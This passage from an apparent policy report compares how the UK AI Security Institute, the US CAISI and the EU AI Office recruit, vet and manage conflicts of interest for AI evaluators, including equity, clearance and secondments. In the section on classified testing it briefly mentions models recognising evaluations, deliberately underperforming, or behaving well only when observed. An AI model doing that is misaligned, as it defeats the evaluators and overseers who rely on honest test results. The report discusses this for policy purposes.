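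The faster route has two drawbacks. All 15 appointments were temporary and ran for 24 months, so AISI may have to replace a head of alignment just as that person has learned how government works. Hiring without open competition also favours people whom existing staff already know, which could narrow the range of views about alignment inside the agency. The interviews test recruits' competence but do little to prevent that narrowing.

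### CAISI: faster selection, citizens only

Ordinary American federal hiring also starts with a public notice. Human resources staff check which applicants are eligible, rate and rank them, give qualifying military veterans preference, and send a shortlist to the hiring manager. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sets the standards, and agencies have some discretion over how to apply them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service*. A plan issued in May 2025 is meant to speed up hiring and put more weight on skills.

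The average federal hire took 101 days in the 2024 financial year, according to OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals*, and the target for 2026 and 2027 is 80 days. AI researchers supposedly expect hiring to take a week.

CAISI's main way to hire faster is direct-hire authority, which OPM can grant when an agency faces a severe shortage of candidates or a critical hiring need. OPM's *Direct Hire Authority* explains that an agency using it can appoint any qualified applicant without rating and ranking candidates or applying veterans' preference or the "rule of three", under which managers had to choose from the top three candidates. The agency must still publish the vacancy and check qualifications, citizenship and suitability. A government-wide authority for AI jobs covers grades 9 to 15 of the standard pay scale and runs until the end of 2028, unless OPM ends it sooner.

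Direct hire speeds up the choice between applicants but not the advertising period before it or the background checks after it. CAISI advertised for an AI research scientist from 4 to 29 December 2025, and the NIST notice required US citizenship. Someone who applied on the first day would have waited 25 days for the vacancy to close, more than three times the one-week norm, before selection and background checks.

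The conditions of a CAISI job may also put off researchers, who would have to give up a developer's job for a much less secure one. A more recent NIST notice, for a scientist to study AI systems in real workplaces, requires a drug test and an annual financial disclosure. The agency may impose a one-year trial period, after which the job ends unless it certifies in writing that keeping the employee serves the public interest. The appointment can run for up to four years without a new competition.

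Agencies can also avoid competitive hiring by using the excepted service, which often lets them recruit particular people. Direct-hire authority doesn't apply to excepted jobs, because Congress wrote it for the competitive service only. OPM created an excepted-service route for AI in December 2023, but Government Executive (2024) reported that it covered only temporary jobs supporting the use of AI, for up to two years, and excluded technical positions, so agencies couldn't use it to hire the people who test models. Mahmood wants OPM to exempt AI jobs more broadly and proposes a new authority that would let each agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the usual rules.

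Mahmood also argues that direct hire makes selecting candidates easier but that attracting suitable ones is the greater challenge. This seems right for CAISI. Its notices already use direct hire, so a wider pool of applicants would probably help it more than further changes to the selection rules.

### The EU AI Office: a database and a test

A candidate for the AI Office needs EU citizenship, a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another. An Irish engineer who speaks only English would not qualify.

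The candidate then has to register both for the AI Office's own call and in the database of the European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO), which handles recruitment for the EU institutions. Selection doesn't start until a vacancy arises, when the European Commission searches its list of interested candidates and may invite the best matches to take EPSO's computer-based multiple-choice tests, attend an interview, or both. Candidates must pass the tests before the Commission can recruit them, but passing doesn't guarantee an offer.

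The latest call closed on 8 September 2026 for jobs that will open during 2027. A specialist who applied on the last day would wait 115 days to start on 1 January 2027, or about fifteen months to start that December. The database suits an institution that expects to recruit many similar officials over several years, but a researcher who already has an offer from a developer is unlikely to wait that long.

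If the Commission grants every extension, a specialist can stay for six years, longer than a CAISI appointment or one of AISI's 24-month exceptions.

### Clearance levels and waiting times

Security clearance is a government's formal decision, after vetting, that a person may see classified information. Britain's main levels are the Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC), Security Check (SC) and Developed Vetting (DV). A CTC is mainly for people who work near likely terrorist targets or with information useful to terrorists. It does not itself give access to secret files. The American levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret.

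| Clearance | What it is normally for | Main eligibility rule | Official time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK CTC | Sensitive sites and information | Usually 2 or more years' recent UK residence | 25-day target (2022) |
| UK SC | Regular access to Secret material | Usually 2 or more years' recent UK residence | 25-day target (2022) |
| UK DV | Regular access to Top Secret material | Usually 10 or more years' UK residence | 95-day target (2022) |
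| US Secret | Secret material | US citizenship | 85-day average (early 2026) |
| US Top Secret | Top Secret material | US citizenship | 148-day average (early 2026) |

The residence periods are the ones AISI gives its applicants. The British times are targets because the government does not publish current averages. When a member of parliament asked for them in November 2025, the Cabinet Office minister replied only that the vetting service was meeting its targets (Jarvis, 2025, *Vetting*). The minister added that it had done so consistently since April 2024 (Jarvis, 2025, *Government Departments*), and again declined to release detailed figures in 2026 (Jarvis, 2026, *Defence*). The service regularly reviews its targets, so the current ones may differ from those in the table.

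Vetting had been much slower. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) found that the service completed only 7 per cent of DV cases within 95 days in April 2022. By November the figure had reached 54 per cent for DV cases, and 36 per cent for CTC and SC cases.

The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting reform, published the American averages in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. They cover January to March 2026 and measure the time from when an agency starts collecting the applicant's information to the final decision. Top Secret cases had averaged 205 days in the previous quarter, so the improvement was large, but the government's goals are 75 days for Top Secret and 40 for Secret. The averages exclude the slowest tenth of cases.

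Average waits are longer when every case is included. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reports an official average of 243 days for contractors seeking Top Secret clearance and 197 for Secret. At both levels, officials took longer to decide than investigators took to gather the information. These figures cover contractors, so they don't directly apply to CAISI's federal recruits, but a candidate with an unusual history could easily wait longer than 148 days.

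GAO, the audit office of Congress, has judged the American data not reliable enough for proper oversight. According to Jones, in *DCSA Processing Times*, GAO found errors in 36 of the 42 timeliness statistics it sampled from 2024. Agencies say they have since corrected the calculation.

Most recruits can start work before the final vetting decision. Agencies can make a preliminary determination from quick checks such as fingerprints. This took an average of 24 days in April to June 2026 for the high-risk group that includes Top Secret cases. About 80 per cent of people undergoing vetting can start work this way, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, although only about half of agencies had supplied data. Recruits who start early can do unclassified work, but a preliminary determination alone does not give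 them access to classified intelligence.

### Which jobs need clearance

CAISI requires security clearance for some roles. NIST requires a cyber specialist who will help assess models' hacking abilities to hold a current TS/SCI clearance, which combines Top Secret clearance with access to "sensitive compartmented information", mostly intelligence that could reveal sources or methods. CAISI set the same condition for the leader of its chemical and biological evaluations. Its notice for the scientist studying AI in workplaces doesn't mention clearance.

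The word "current" means that CAISI will not sponsor even a strong candidate for a new clearance for these jobs. This makes sense for an agency that needs someone immediately. Within the US defence department, transferring an existing clearance takes one day on average, according to Jones, while a new one takes months. But people who already have TS/SCI access have mostly worked for the armed forces, intelligence agencies or their contractors, so the condition rules out most people who have spent their careers training frontier models.

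Work on alignment seldom needs clearance. Reviewers who read test transcripts, check whether a model recognises an evaluation or question a developer's statistics are handling trade secrets, which a confidentiality agreement can protect. AISI requires vetting for only some roles, and the AI Office's call for technology specialists doesn't list clearance among its conditions. The case for clearance is strongest in cyber, chemical and biological testing, where evaluators have to know what hostile states and terrorists can already do.

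### How the rules shrink the pool

Frontier AI research in the United States relies heavily on immigrants. MacroPolo, a think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, studied the backgrounds of researchers with papers at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, one of the main meetings in machine learning. Among top-tier researchers working at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States.

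If first degrees matched citizenship exactly, CAISI could consider fewer than four in ten of these researchers. The real share is probably higher because many immigrants later become citizens, although some foreign students take first degrees in America. The data are four years old and cover people who publish, whereas developers now keep much of their best work private. Still, a citizenship rule excludes a much larger share of candidates here than when an agency is hiring accountants.

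The effect of each rule depends on both a researcher's nationality and where they have lived. The table shows how the usual rules apply to four invented researchers, all with the right technical skills.

| Researcher | AISI technical job | UK clearance allowed by usual residence rules | CAISI job | AI Office job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian, three years in London | Yes | CTC and SC | No | No |
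| American, last five years in San Francisco | Yes | None at first | Yes | No |
| Briton, last five years in San Francisco | Yes | None at first | No | No |
| French citizen, ten years in London | Yes | CTC, SC and DV | No | Yes |

AISI can consider all four because it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Its non-technical jobs follow the ordinary civil service nationality rules, so the Brazilian could test a model for AISI but might not be eligible to write policy advice there.

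A British researcher who has spent years at a San Francisco developer has exactly the experience AISI needs, but those years abroad can count against them when they return and apply for clearance. For two years, AISI might have a recruit who understands how developers train frontier models but cannot see intelligence about how people might misuse them. The usual DV rule could delay access to the most sensitive work for much longer.

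Residence rules exist mainly because vetting officers need records and references they can check. Some employers apply these rules more flexibly. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, says its more sensitive defence roles typically require five to ten years' residence in the UK or another NATO country, so time in San Francisco could count. But the institute also warns that a candidate's birthplace, foreign connections and present or past nationalities can restrict eligibility. When recruiting an engineer to study AI-enabled hacking, it required applicants to give their nationality at birth and town of birth. A naturalised British citizen with family in China might satisfy the residence rule and still be unable to take such a job.

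Under a narrow exception in a 1995 executive order, US agencies can give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access to particular classified information, up to the level that the US government would share with that person's own country. This could help with a British or Canadian specialist on a specific project, but hardly with a Chinese one. It doesn't make any of them eligible for a CAISI job that requires citizenship.

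The vetting process may deter even eligible people. The Performance Accountability Council acknowledges that many qualified candidates have passed up government jobs to avoid it. Applicants must disclose a great deal about their private lives and may then hear nothing for months, whereas a job at a developer involves neither.

### Classified testing

American testing of frontier models is moving towards agencies that do classified work, and a June 2026 executive order called for government access to new models before release. More of the people who evaluate these models will therefore need security clearance.

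Cleared staff can interpret some results far better than anyone else. Suppose a model finds a way into a water company's control system. Any competent tester can measure how often the attack succeeds, but one with access to intelligence may also know that a hostile state already uses the same technique, in which case the model adds little to the threat, or that several states have tried and failed to develop it. CAISI's cyber job is largely to make this kind of comparison and explain it to senior officials.

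This gain would come with fewer experts and less publication. Outside researchers found fault with Anthropic's staff survey and its monitoring because they could see some of the evidence and publish their objections. Neither METR nor a university could repeat a classified evaluation, and the developer's own engineers might learn that their model had failed but not why. Classification would also create an access gap inside government, since an alignment specialist without clearance could not be told what a cleared colleague in the same agency knew.

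An agency can reduce the problem by having uncleared specialists design the evaluations, run them and publish their methods, while a small cleared team compares the results with intelligence. CAISI's notices suggest roughly this division. It fails when the test itself is secret, for example because its questions reveal how to make a weapon. The people most likely to notice that a model had recognised the test, or was deliberately underperforming, might then lack the clearance to see it.

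Classification is easier to justify for tests of weapons knowledge than for tests of alignment. Intelligence files can help an official judge how dangerous a new hacking technique is, but they reveal little about whether a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being observed. An agency hiring for alignment tests should be reluctant to require a clearance, because experienced alignment researchers would help it more than additional cleared staff.

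## Conflict-of-interest rules and financial stakes in developers

A researcher who passes recruitment and vetting may still own part of a company the agency examines. People who have spent several years training frontier models usually have a stake in at least one developer, and those who have changed jobs may have stakes in two. Many others hold shares in Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind.

Even an honest expert may judge a model more leniently when a negative finding would cost them money. Joe Carlsmith accepted equity when he joined Anthropic to work on the character of its Claude models, and acknowledged "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives" in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*. One reader replied that people who evaluate a model should first make sure they wouldn't lose huge sums by finding it unsafe. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety in September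 2026, left two months before any of his equity vested and so had nothing to gain from the company's valuation, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Longer-serving researchers, whom a regulator would most like to hire, rarely leave without equity.

### The American ban and its exceptions

Section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for federal officials to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter when they know they have a financial interest in it. The ban covers advice and investigation as well as decisions. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, or five years for a wilful offence.

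A "particular matter" concerns specific companies or a small, identifiable group of them. A test of one developer's model would almost certainly count, and so would a rule for all frontier developers. General research into how models recognise tests probably would not.

The matter must also have a direct and predictable effect on the official's interest. A guide to assets from the Office of Government Ethics explains that, for shareholders, an effect on the company is enough. A scientist at CAISI who owned Anthropic shares could not justify testing an Anthropic model by arguing that the result wouldn't move the share price.

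Shares owned by a spouse or minor child count as the official's own. If the spouse works for a developer but owns no equity in it, the criminal ban covers only matters that would affect the spouse's job, pay or benefits. A separate impartiality rule still applies to any matter in which the spouse's employer is a party.

An official with a conflict can withdraw from the matter (recusal) or sell the asset (divestiture). Small holdings of listed shares are exempt. The limit is $15,000 if the companies are parties to the matter and $25,000 if they are only affected by it, as a rival might be. For rules that apply to a whole industry, officials may hold up to $25,000 in any one affected company and $50,000 in all of them together. Shares in private companies, stock options and restricted stock units are not exempt, whatever their value.

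The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the lowest limit from $5,000 to $15,000. Adjusted for inflation, the new limit would be about $27,000 today. Agencies can also ban certain holdings outright, which removes the exemption. In an example in the Code of Federal Regulations, a bank regulator's employee breaks such a ban by buying $2,000 of bank stock.

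Officials with larger holdings can ask for a waiver. To grant one, the person responsible for their appointment must first decide in writing that the interest is too small to be likely to affect their work. The test is looser for temporary "special government employees" on advisory committees, who may serve if the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict.

The investor David Sacks was the White House's AI and cryptocurrency adviser. He served as a special government employee, limited to 130 days' work, and received waivers in 2025 for his holdings in both industries. According to *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026), he now co-chairs a presidential advisory council whose members include Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. It can therefore be easier under American law for a technology billionaire to advise the president than for a researcher with $20,000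 of shares to test models.

Federal conflict-of-interest law mainly covers officials' current assets and relationships (Congressional Research Service, 2015) and has only limited rules on past employers. The most important here is the impartiality rule, under which officials should not work on a matter involving a company as a party within a year of leaving it if a reasonable person would question their impartiality. They can do so only with authorisation. Some presidents have made appointees sign stricter pledges, but Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's version in January 2025.

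### Tax on a forced sale

Selling shares can mean a large tax bill. Under the U.S. Code's *Sale of property to comply with conflict-of-interest requirements*, officials can defer tax on the gain if they have a "certificate of divestiture" and reinvest the proceeds within 60 days. They may reinvest only in assets that are unlikely to cause another conflict, such as government bonds and diversified funds.

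*Divestiture of Stock and Purchase of Bonds*, a legal opinion about an incoming Treasury secretary, makes clear that only officials qualify for the certificate. They must also obtain it before they sell. A researcher who leaves a developer and sells everything before starting a government job therefore gets no deferral.

The certificate also defers only capital gains. In an example in the Code of Federal Regulations, a Commerce Department employee must sell shares acquired through an employer's stock options but cannot defer the gain, because tax law treats it as ordinary income. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and many of its potential recruits have been paid in options.

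### British and European rules

The British rules rely more on declaration and a manager's judgment. Under the Civil Service Management Code, civil servants may invest freely unless their work requires limits. If they could use their official position to benefit shareholdings that they or their immediate family own, they must declare them and follow instructions to keep, sell or manage them. They must not take part in decisions that could affect the value of their investments.

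The code sets no financial threshold, and breaches normally lead to discipline rather than prosecution. It leaves much to the department's discretion, particularly at AISI, which makes few formal decisions about companies. In 2023, the government chose Ian Hogarth, an investor with a stake in Anthropic, to chair the taskforce that became AISI, and agreed measures with him to manage such conflicts.

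The EU's Staff Regulations require candidates to disclose any actual or potential conflict of interest on a form before the job begins, and the institution must take it into account in a reasoned opinion. Staff may not handle a matter in which a personal interest could impair their independence. They must report the problem immediately, and the institution can reassign the matter.

The Staff Regulations also forbid officials to keep or acquire an interest in a company that is under their institution's authority or has dealings with it, if the kind or size of the interest might impair their independence. These rules apply to contract agents too. The ban is especially relevant to the AI Office because of its powers over developers. It sets no monetary threshold, so a few hundred euros' worth of Alphabet shares might be acceptable where a million euros' worth would not.

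### A researcher with Anthropic shares

Suppose that a researcher with dual French and American citizenship, whom all three bodies could hire, leaves Anthropic to start a government job in January 2027. The researcher has:

- 20,000 vested shares, worth $1.66 million at the November listing price of $83;
- 30,000 unvested stock units, worth $2.49 million at the same price;
- an arrangement to sell 7,000 of the vested shares, worth $581,000, once Anthropic has reported its 2026 results.

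A lock-up agreement, which stops employees from selling for a time after a listing, covers the other 13,000 vested shares until later in the year. The shares cost the researcher $20 each for tax purposes, so selling all 20,000 at $83 would produce a capital gain of $1.26 million.

The researcher forfeits the unvested units on leaving. This is the largest loss, and it comes from the employment contract, not conflict law, so it would be the same if the researcher left for a university. In the United States, the forfeited units cause no further conflict, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* (2024), which covers people coming from corporate jobs.

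The vested shares are a conflict from the first day at CAISI, so the researcher could not take part in any matter that would directly and predictably affect Anthropic. Even after the pending sale of 7,000 shares, the researcher would have $1.08 million in the company. To use the $15,000 exemption, they would have to reduce their holding to 180 shares. A waiver seems unlikely because the stake is more than five times the top salary on the standard federal scale.

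| | CAISI | AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | To ethics officials | To the department | On a form, before appointment |
| Anthropic matters before the sale | Closed | Decisions closed; department judges other work | Probably closed |
| Rules for all frontier developers before the sale | Closed | Decisions closed; department judges other work | Probably closed |
| General research on test methods | Open | Open | Open |
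| Anthropic matters after the sale | Need authorisation until a year after leaving Anthropic | Open if the department agrees | Open unless the Commission sees another conflict |
| Tax on the $1.26 million gain | About $300,000, which a certificate can defer | About $300,000, with no deferral | Depends on national law |

Tests of an OpenAI model are harder to classify. Anthropic would not be a party, so in the United States the answer depends on whether the work would directly and predictably affect Anthropic as a competitor. A routine measurement probably wouldn't, but a recommendation to keep OpenAI's model off the market might, and a careful ethics official would keep the researcher from working on it.

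The tax figures assume the top American federal rate of 23.8 per cent on long-term gains and the main British rate of 24 per cent. They leave out state taxes and the small British allowance. A CAISI researcher who sold the 7,000 shares in the week before starting would owe about $105,000 in tax without deferral, but could defer the whole amount by getting a certificate first and selling a few weeks later.

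The researcher would also give up any later growth in the shares, but would avoid any later loss. If the price doubled after a complete sale, they would miss a gain of $1.66 million. If it halved, selling would have saved them $830,000. Selling to comply with conflict law may therefore suit a cautious person with most of their savings in one company.

### Private shares and the Anthropic listing

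The researcher would have been in a worse position before Anthropic listed, because private shares have no exemption and even one could have triggered the American ban. An official might have had to stay away from Anthropic's models for years while waiting for the company to arrange a sale. Anyone with shares in a developer that is still private faces the same problem.

The listing gives former employees' shares a market price, allows them to sell once the lock-up ends, and makes a small remaining holding exempt. The exemption does not cover options or stock units. The listing also creates a new risk, because an unpublished test result may now move a share price. An official who traded on such a result could be guilty of insider dealing, even after declaring the shares.

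### Keeping equity while in government

A developer could try to spare its researcher the $2.49 million loss by letting the units vest early. The Office of Government Ethics warns that accelerated vesting worth more than $10,000 may bar the official for two years from matters in which the company is a party. The bar usually doesn't apply if the company was already following a policy that doesn't favour people entering government. If the units vest after the official has started work, the payment may also break section 209, which makes it a crime for outsiders to supplement a federal salary.

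Stock units that a researcher kept after joining the government would count as a conflict of interest even before they vested. The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (Office of Legal Counsel, March 2026) concluded that when technology workers take unpaid leave to spend a year or two in government, stock units they have already been awarded can continue to vest. The company must not treat employees on government leave better than others on comparable leave, and should make any discretionary award before it nominates someone for the programme.

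That helps a government that wants engineers to modernise its computer systems, but it is of little use to one that wants them to judge frontier models. The lawyers assumed that staff would stay out of every matter affecting their company, and that the company was large, listed and diversified. They did not examine start-ups. An Anthropic employee on leave at CAISI would keep the money but could not work on Anthropic's models or any rules for frontier developers, which make up much of the agency's work.

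### The Collin Burns case

In April 2026, Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, was briefly set to lead CAISI. Accounts differ on what happened.

Burns started on Monday and the White House forced him out on Thursday, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Anonymous sources told the newspaper that officials were concerned about his work for Anthropic, and one said that some senior White House figures had not known in advance that he had been chosen. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also reports that he was removed after four days, and attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

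The Commerce Department chose Burns, but while he was going through onboarding, it replaced him with Chris Fall, a scientist who had served in the first Trump administration. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The department praised Fall's scientific leadership but gave no reason for dropping Burns. Fall resigned after about three months.

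The two accounts of Burns's status are fairly similar, since new employees often go through onboarding in their first week. They differ more on who made the decision and why. The Post's sources attributed the decision to the White House and gave a reason, whereas the department took responsibility for it without giving a reason.

Nothing on the public record suggests that Burns had a legal conflict the usual rules couldn't have handled. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job. If Burns had no Anthropic equity left, the criminal ban would no longer have applied to that company on those grounds. The one-year impartiality rule would have remained, but the department could have authorised him to work on Anthropic matters. Past work for a developer evidently didn't disqualify a candidate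 by itself, because Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, once led alignment work on models at OpenAI.

The timing also suggests a political motive. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a supply-chain risk. The evidence for political distrust of Burns's former employer is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a legal conflict. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the sources were anonymous and Ball was giving an outsider's opinion. Burns's full finances are also not public, and he might have held shares in OpenAI.

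The department knew where Burns had worked when it chose him, and it should have settled whether that ruled him out before he moved. There was a reasonable argument against appointing him, because Anthropic's Mythos Preview model was then one of the most urgent cases for any government evaluator, and without authorisation he would have had to leave it to others.

For other researchers, the episode is more discouraging than the conflict rules. A candidate can sell shares, wait out a year or ask for authorisation, but cannot undo having worked for a company the White House dislikes. Candidates who give up equity also don't get it back if the job lasts only four days.

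### Strict or flexible rules

The case for strict rules on financial holdings is strong. If a critical finding cut Anthropic's share price by 5 per cent, the researcher in the example would lose $83,000, or about 42 per cent of a year's pay at the federal ceiling. Most people would find that hard to ignore, and the public couldn't tell who had ignored it. A fixed limit also protects officials, who can show that their holdings were too small to matter. Under the British approach, managers decide this case by case, and they may be tempted to be lenient when they badly need the expert.

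Strict rules matter most at the AI Office, whose findings can lead to fines. AISI can have more flexible rules, though its findings could still damage a company's reputation.

Recusal rules covering past employers are harder to defend when they last a long time. Suppose an agency has six alignment specialists, two each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and bars each of them from work involving their former employer. Four specialists can still examine any one of these companies' models, but none of the four has seen how that company trains them. The recused specialists can't brief the others, because giving advice counts as taking part. After a year's recusal, much of what they knew about the company may be out of date.

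Past employment can bias a reviewer. Former colleagues may be friends, and a person who resigned in protest may be too ready to find fault. Selling shares does nothing about either problem, and waiting a year does little. An agency can guard against both better by disclosing the connection and pairing the reviewer with someone from another company.

Congress and developers could also make it easier for incoming officials to sell their equity. Congress could extend the tax deferral to people who have accepted a federal job but not yet started. A developer could release departing staff from a lock-up, which would probably cause fewer problems than accelerating their vesting. The Office of Government Ethics generally allows early payment of equity that a person already owns, since only the timing changes.

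In 1961, shortly before Congress passed the present conflict-of-interest laws, President Kennedy warned against "wholly unnecessary obstacles to recruiting qualified people for government service". Requiring a safety evaluator to sell a million dollars of a developer's shares is a necessary obstacle, but the need to bar that evaluator from work involving the developer for a year after the sale is much less clear. American agencies can already authorise such work within that year.

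## Secondments and moves between government and developers

An agency that can't hire an expert may be able to borrow one through a secondment, which lets a researcher spend a year or two in government without giving up a permanent job. The researcher's usual employer often keeps paying their normal salary, which avoids the limits of government pay scales. But the researcher still has an outside employer, which is awkward when that employer is a frontier developer.

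### Ways to borrow staff

| Scheme | Who may send staff | Who pays | Usual length | Ethics rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK secondment | Companies, charities, universities, public bodies | Negotiable; the department often reimburses the salary | Up to 2 years | Civil service conduct rules and the secondment agreement |
| UK consulting contract | Any firm or independent specialist | The department pays a fee | Set by contract | Conflict and confidentiality clauses in the contract |
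| US Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) assignment | Universities, state, local and tribal governments, federal research centres, qualifying nonprofits | Negotiable; the agency can reimburse the salary | Up to 2 years, extendable to 4 | Federal conflict-of-interest laws and conduct rules |
| Guest researcher at NIST | Companies, universities, other research bodies | Usually the home employer | Set by agreement | Mainly the agreement, since guests are not federal employees |
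| EU seconded national expert | Mainly public administrations and intergovernmental bodies | The home employer pays the salary and the Commission pays allowances | Up to 2 years, extendable to 4 and exceptionally 6 | The Commission's own rules on experts' conflicts and confidentiality |

British departments can take staff on secondment from a wide range of organisations, including companies. According to openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*, the technology firm Faculty placed an employee in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank and consultancy, hired the senior civil servant who led the government's AI programme, then seconded them back to do the same job.

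That arrangement may have exposed a gap in the British rules on jobs after government. The *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* expressly cover civil servants on loan to other organisations, but don't mention outsiders on loan to the civil service. An engineer lent by a developer to a department might therefore return to the developer without asking permission.

Consulting contracts suit short, well-defined jobs, such as building a test of a model's hacking ability. The taskforce that became AISI worked with several outside evaluators in 2023, including ARC Evals, which later became METR. A contractor can start quickly but leaves with much of the experience when the contract ends, so an agency that relies on contractors may never learn to judge their work.

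The American IPA scheme excludes profit-making companies, so a university could use it to lend a researcher to CAISI but OpenAI could not. For decades the National Science Foundation has filled many of its scientific posts with academics on IPA assignments, and it can reimburse salaries above the federal ceiling. CAISI could use the same method to pay a senior professor a normal academic salary without waiting for Congress to change the pay scale. The professor would have to stay out of matters that affected the university's finances, but few model evaluations would affect them.

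NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also offers guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits, but gives no terms for pay, length or ethics. NIST has long hosted guests from industry in its laboratories. This works well when a company's engineer helps develop a measurement standard that everyone will use, but badly for checking the company's own safety claims, because guests are not subject to most of the criminal conflict-of-interest laws that bind federal employees.

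The EU AI Office can borrow national experts from member states' cybersecurity agencies and, in some cases, public research institutes. These experts must work solely in the EU's interest during the secondment, and they normally can't commit the Commission on their own. A French government scientist could therefore analyse a developer's test results, but an official would make the formal decision. The scheme moves expertise around the public sector without adding to it, and most member states have few people who have worked on frontier models.

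Secondments are most useful for bringing in academics and nonprofit researchers, whose employers have less at stake in an agency's findings than developers do. To hire people who know how developers train their models, the agency usually has to persuade them to leave their jobs.

### From developers into government

Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team became METR. In April 2024 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, made him head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). He had also been a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, and stepped down when he took the government job.

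Geoffrey Irving moved more directly, from Google DeepMind to AISI. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recalls that AISI asked within days for help with the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made in May 2024. Few career civil servants could have given that help. In May 2026, Irving announced plans, for family reasons, to return to the San Francisco area and start a nonprofit for alignment research. Irving remains an adviser to AISI, so it keeps some of that expertise despite losing a full-time chief scientist.

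Jade Leung went from OpenAI to AISI, where she became chief technology officer. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's AI adviser, splitting her time between the two jobs, according to UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to the prime minister* (2025). Her predecessor as adviser, the investor Matt Clifford, later took a job at Anthropic.

### From government to developers

Most of the officials publicly known to have joined developers worked on policy or security, not on testing models. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of what became CAISI, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic later that year. Rishi Sunak, who launched AISI as prime minister, has become a senior adviser to Anthropic, and his former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, works on its external affairs.

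Developers have also hired from the Trump administration. The Chinese news agency Cailian (财联社) lists several examples in *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026). In September 2026 Sihao Huang, who had led the AI team at the White House science office, became Anthropic's head of frontier compute strategy. Thomas Lind, who had worked on AI policy for the national cyber director, joined OpenAI's national security policy team. Michelle Nie Duncan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the agency that companies knew the administration could affect their business in many ways. She also thought that officials who wanted to shape AI governance could often have more influence inside a developer, the opposite of Irving's reason for leaving a developer.

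Developers hire from government for protection against foreign spies as well as for political connections. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs monitoring its own staff, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). These hires could make it harder for CAISI to fill the jobs that require a current clearance, because it and the developers now recruit from the same agencies.

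Britain publishes the terms on which senior civil servants leave. Two of the six decisions that DSIT listed for 2025 concern moves to Anthropic. Daisy McGregor, deputy director for international AI policy, left on 28 February and started in Anthropic's policy division 18 days later. The department told McGregor not to deal with the British government for three months and not to lobby it for a year on policies that would particularly benefit Anthropic, but allowed work on every part of a recent cooperation agreement between Anthropic and the government. James Lowe, the head of AI engineering, left on 1 December and joined Anthropic's technical staff the next day. Lowe had to keep government information confidential and meet some routine conditions, but was not banned from lobbying.

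DSIT (2026) listed four more decisions for January to March 2026, none involving a frontier developer. The department made none of the ten people wait before starting a new job. None of the ten job titles mentions AISI, but the lists leave out staff below the senior civil service, so an ordinary AISI researcher could join a developer without appearing in them.

The best-documented dispute concerns Clifford, who chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science. On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Clifford would manage its international affairs. The science minister told Parliament that officials had known since 31 July and had decided he could keep the ARIA job if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic (McDonald, 2026). Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest"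 in a letter (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford decided to resign on 6 September.

Accounts differ on how much choice Clifford had about resigning. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Guardian described a resignation forced by senior MPs, whereas Clifford said he wanted to avoid distracting from ARIA's work. He agreed to stay until 6 November to allow a handover, and the government barred any new partnership between ARIA and Anthropic in the meantime. ARIA does not regulate developers, so the case provides little evidence about leniency in testing. It does show that a recusal plan accepted by officials can still fail to satisfy Parliament.

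A list of prominent names can make such moves look more common than they are. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group critical of corporate influence, lists former Biden officials with ties to the AI industry (Beaty (2026), in *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*), but a list of those who joined can't show what share of all departing officials they were. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* starts from a defined group, 27 former federal chief AI officers, and finds that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers.

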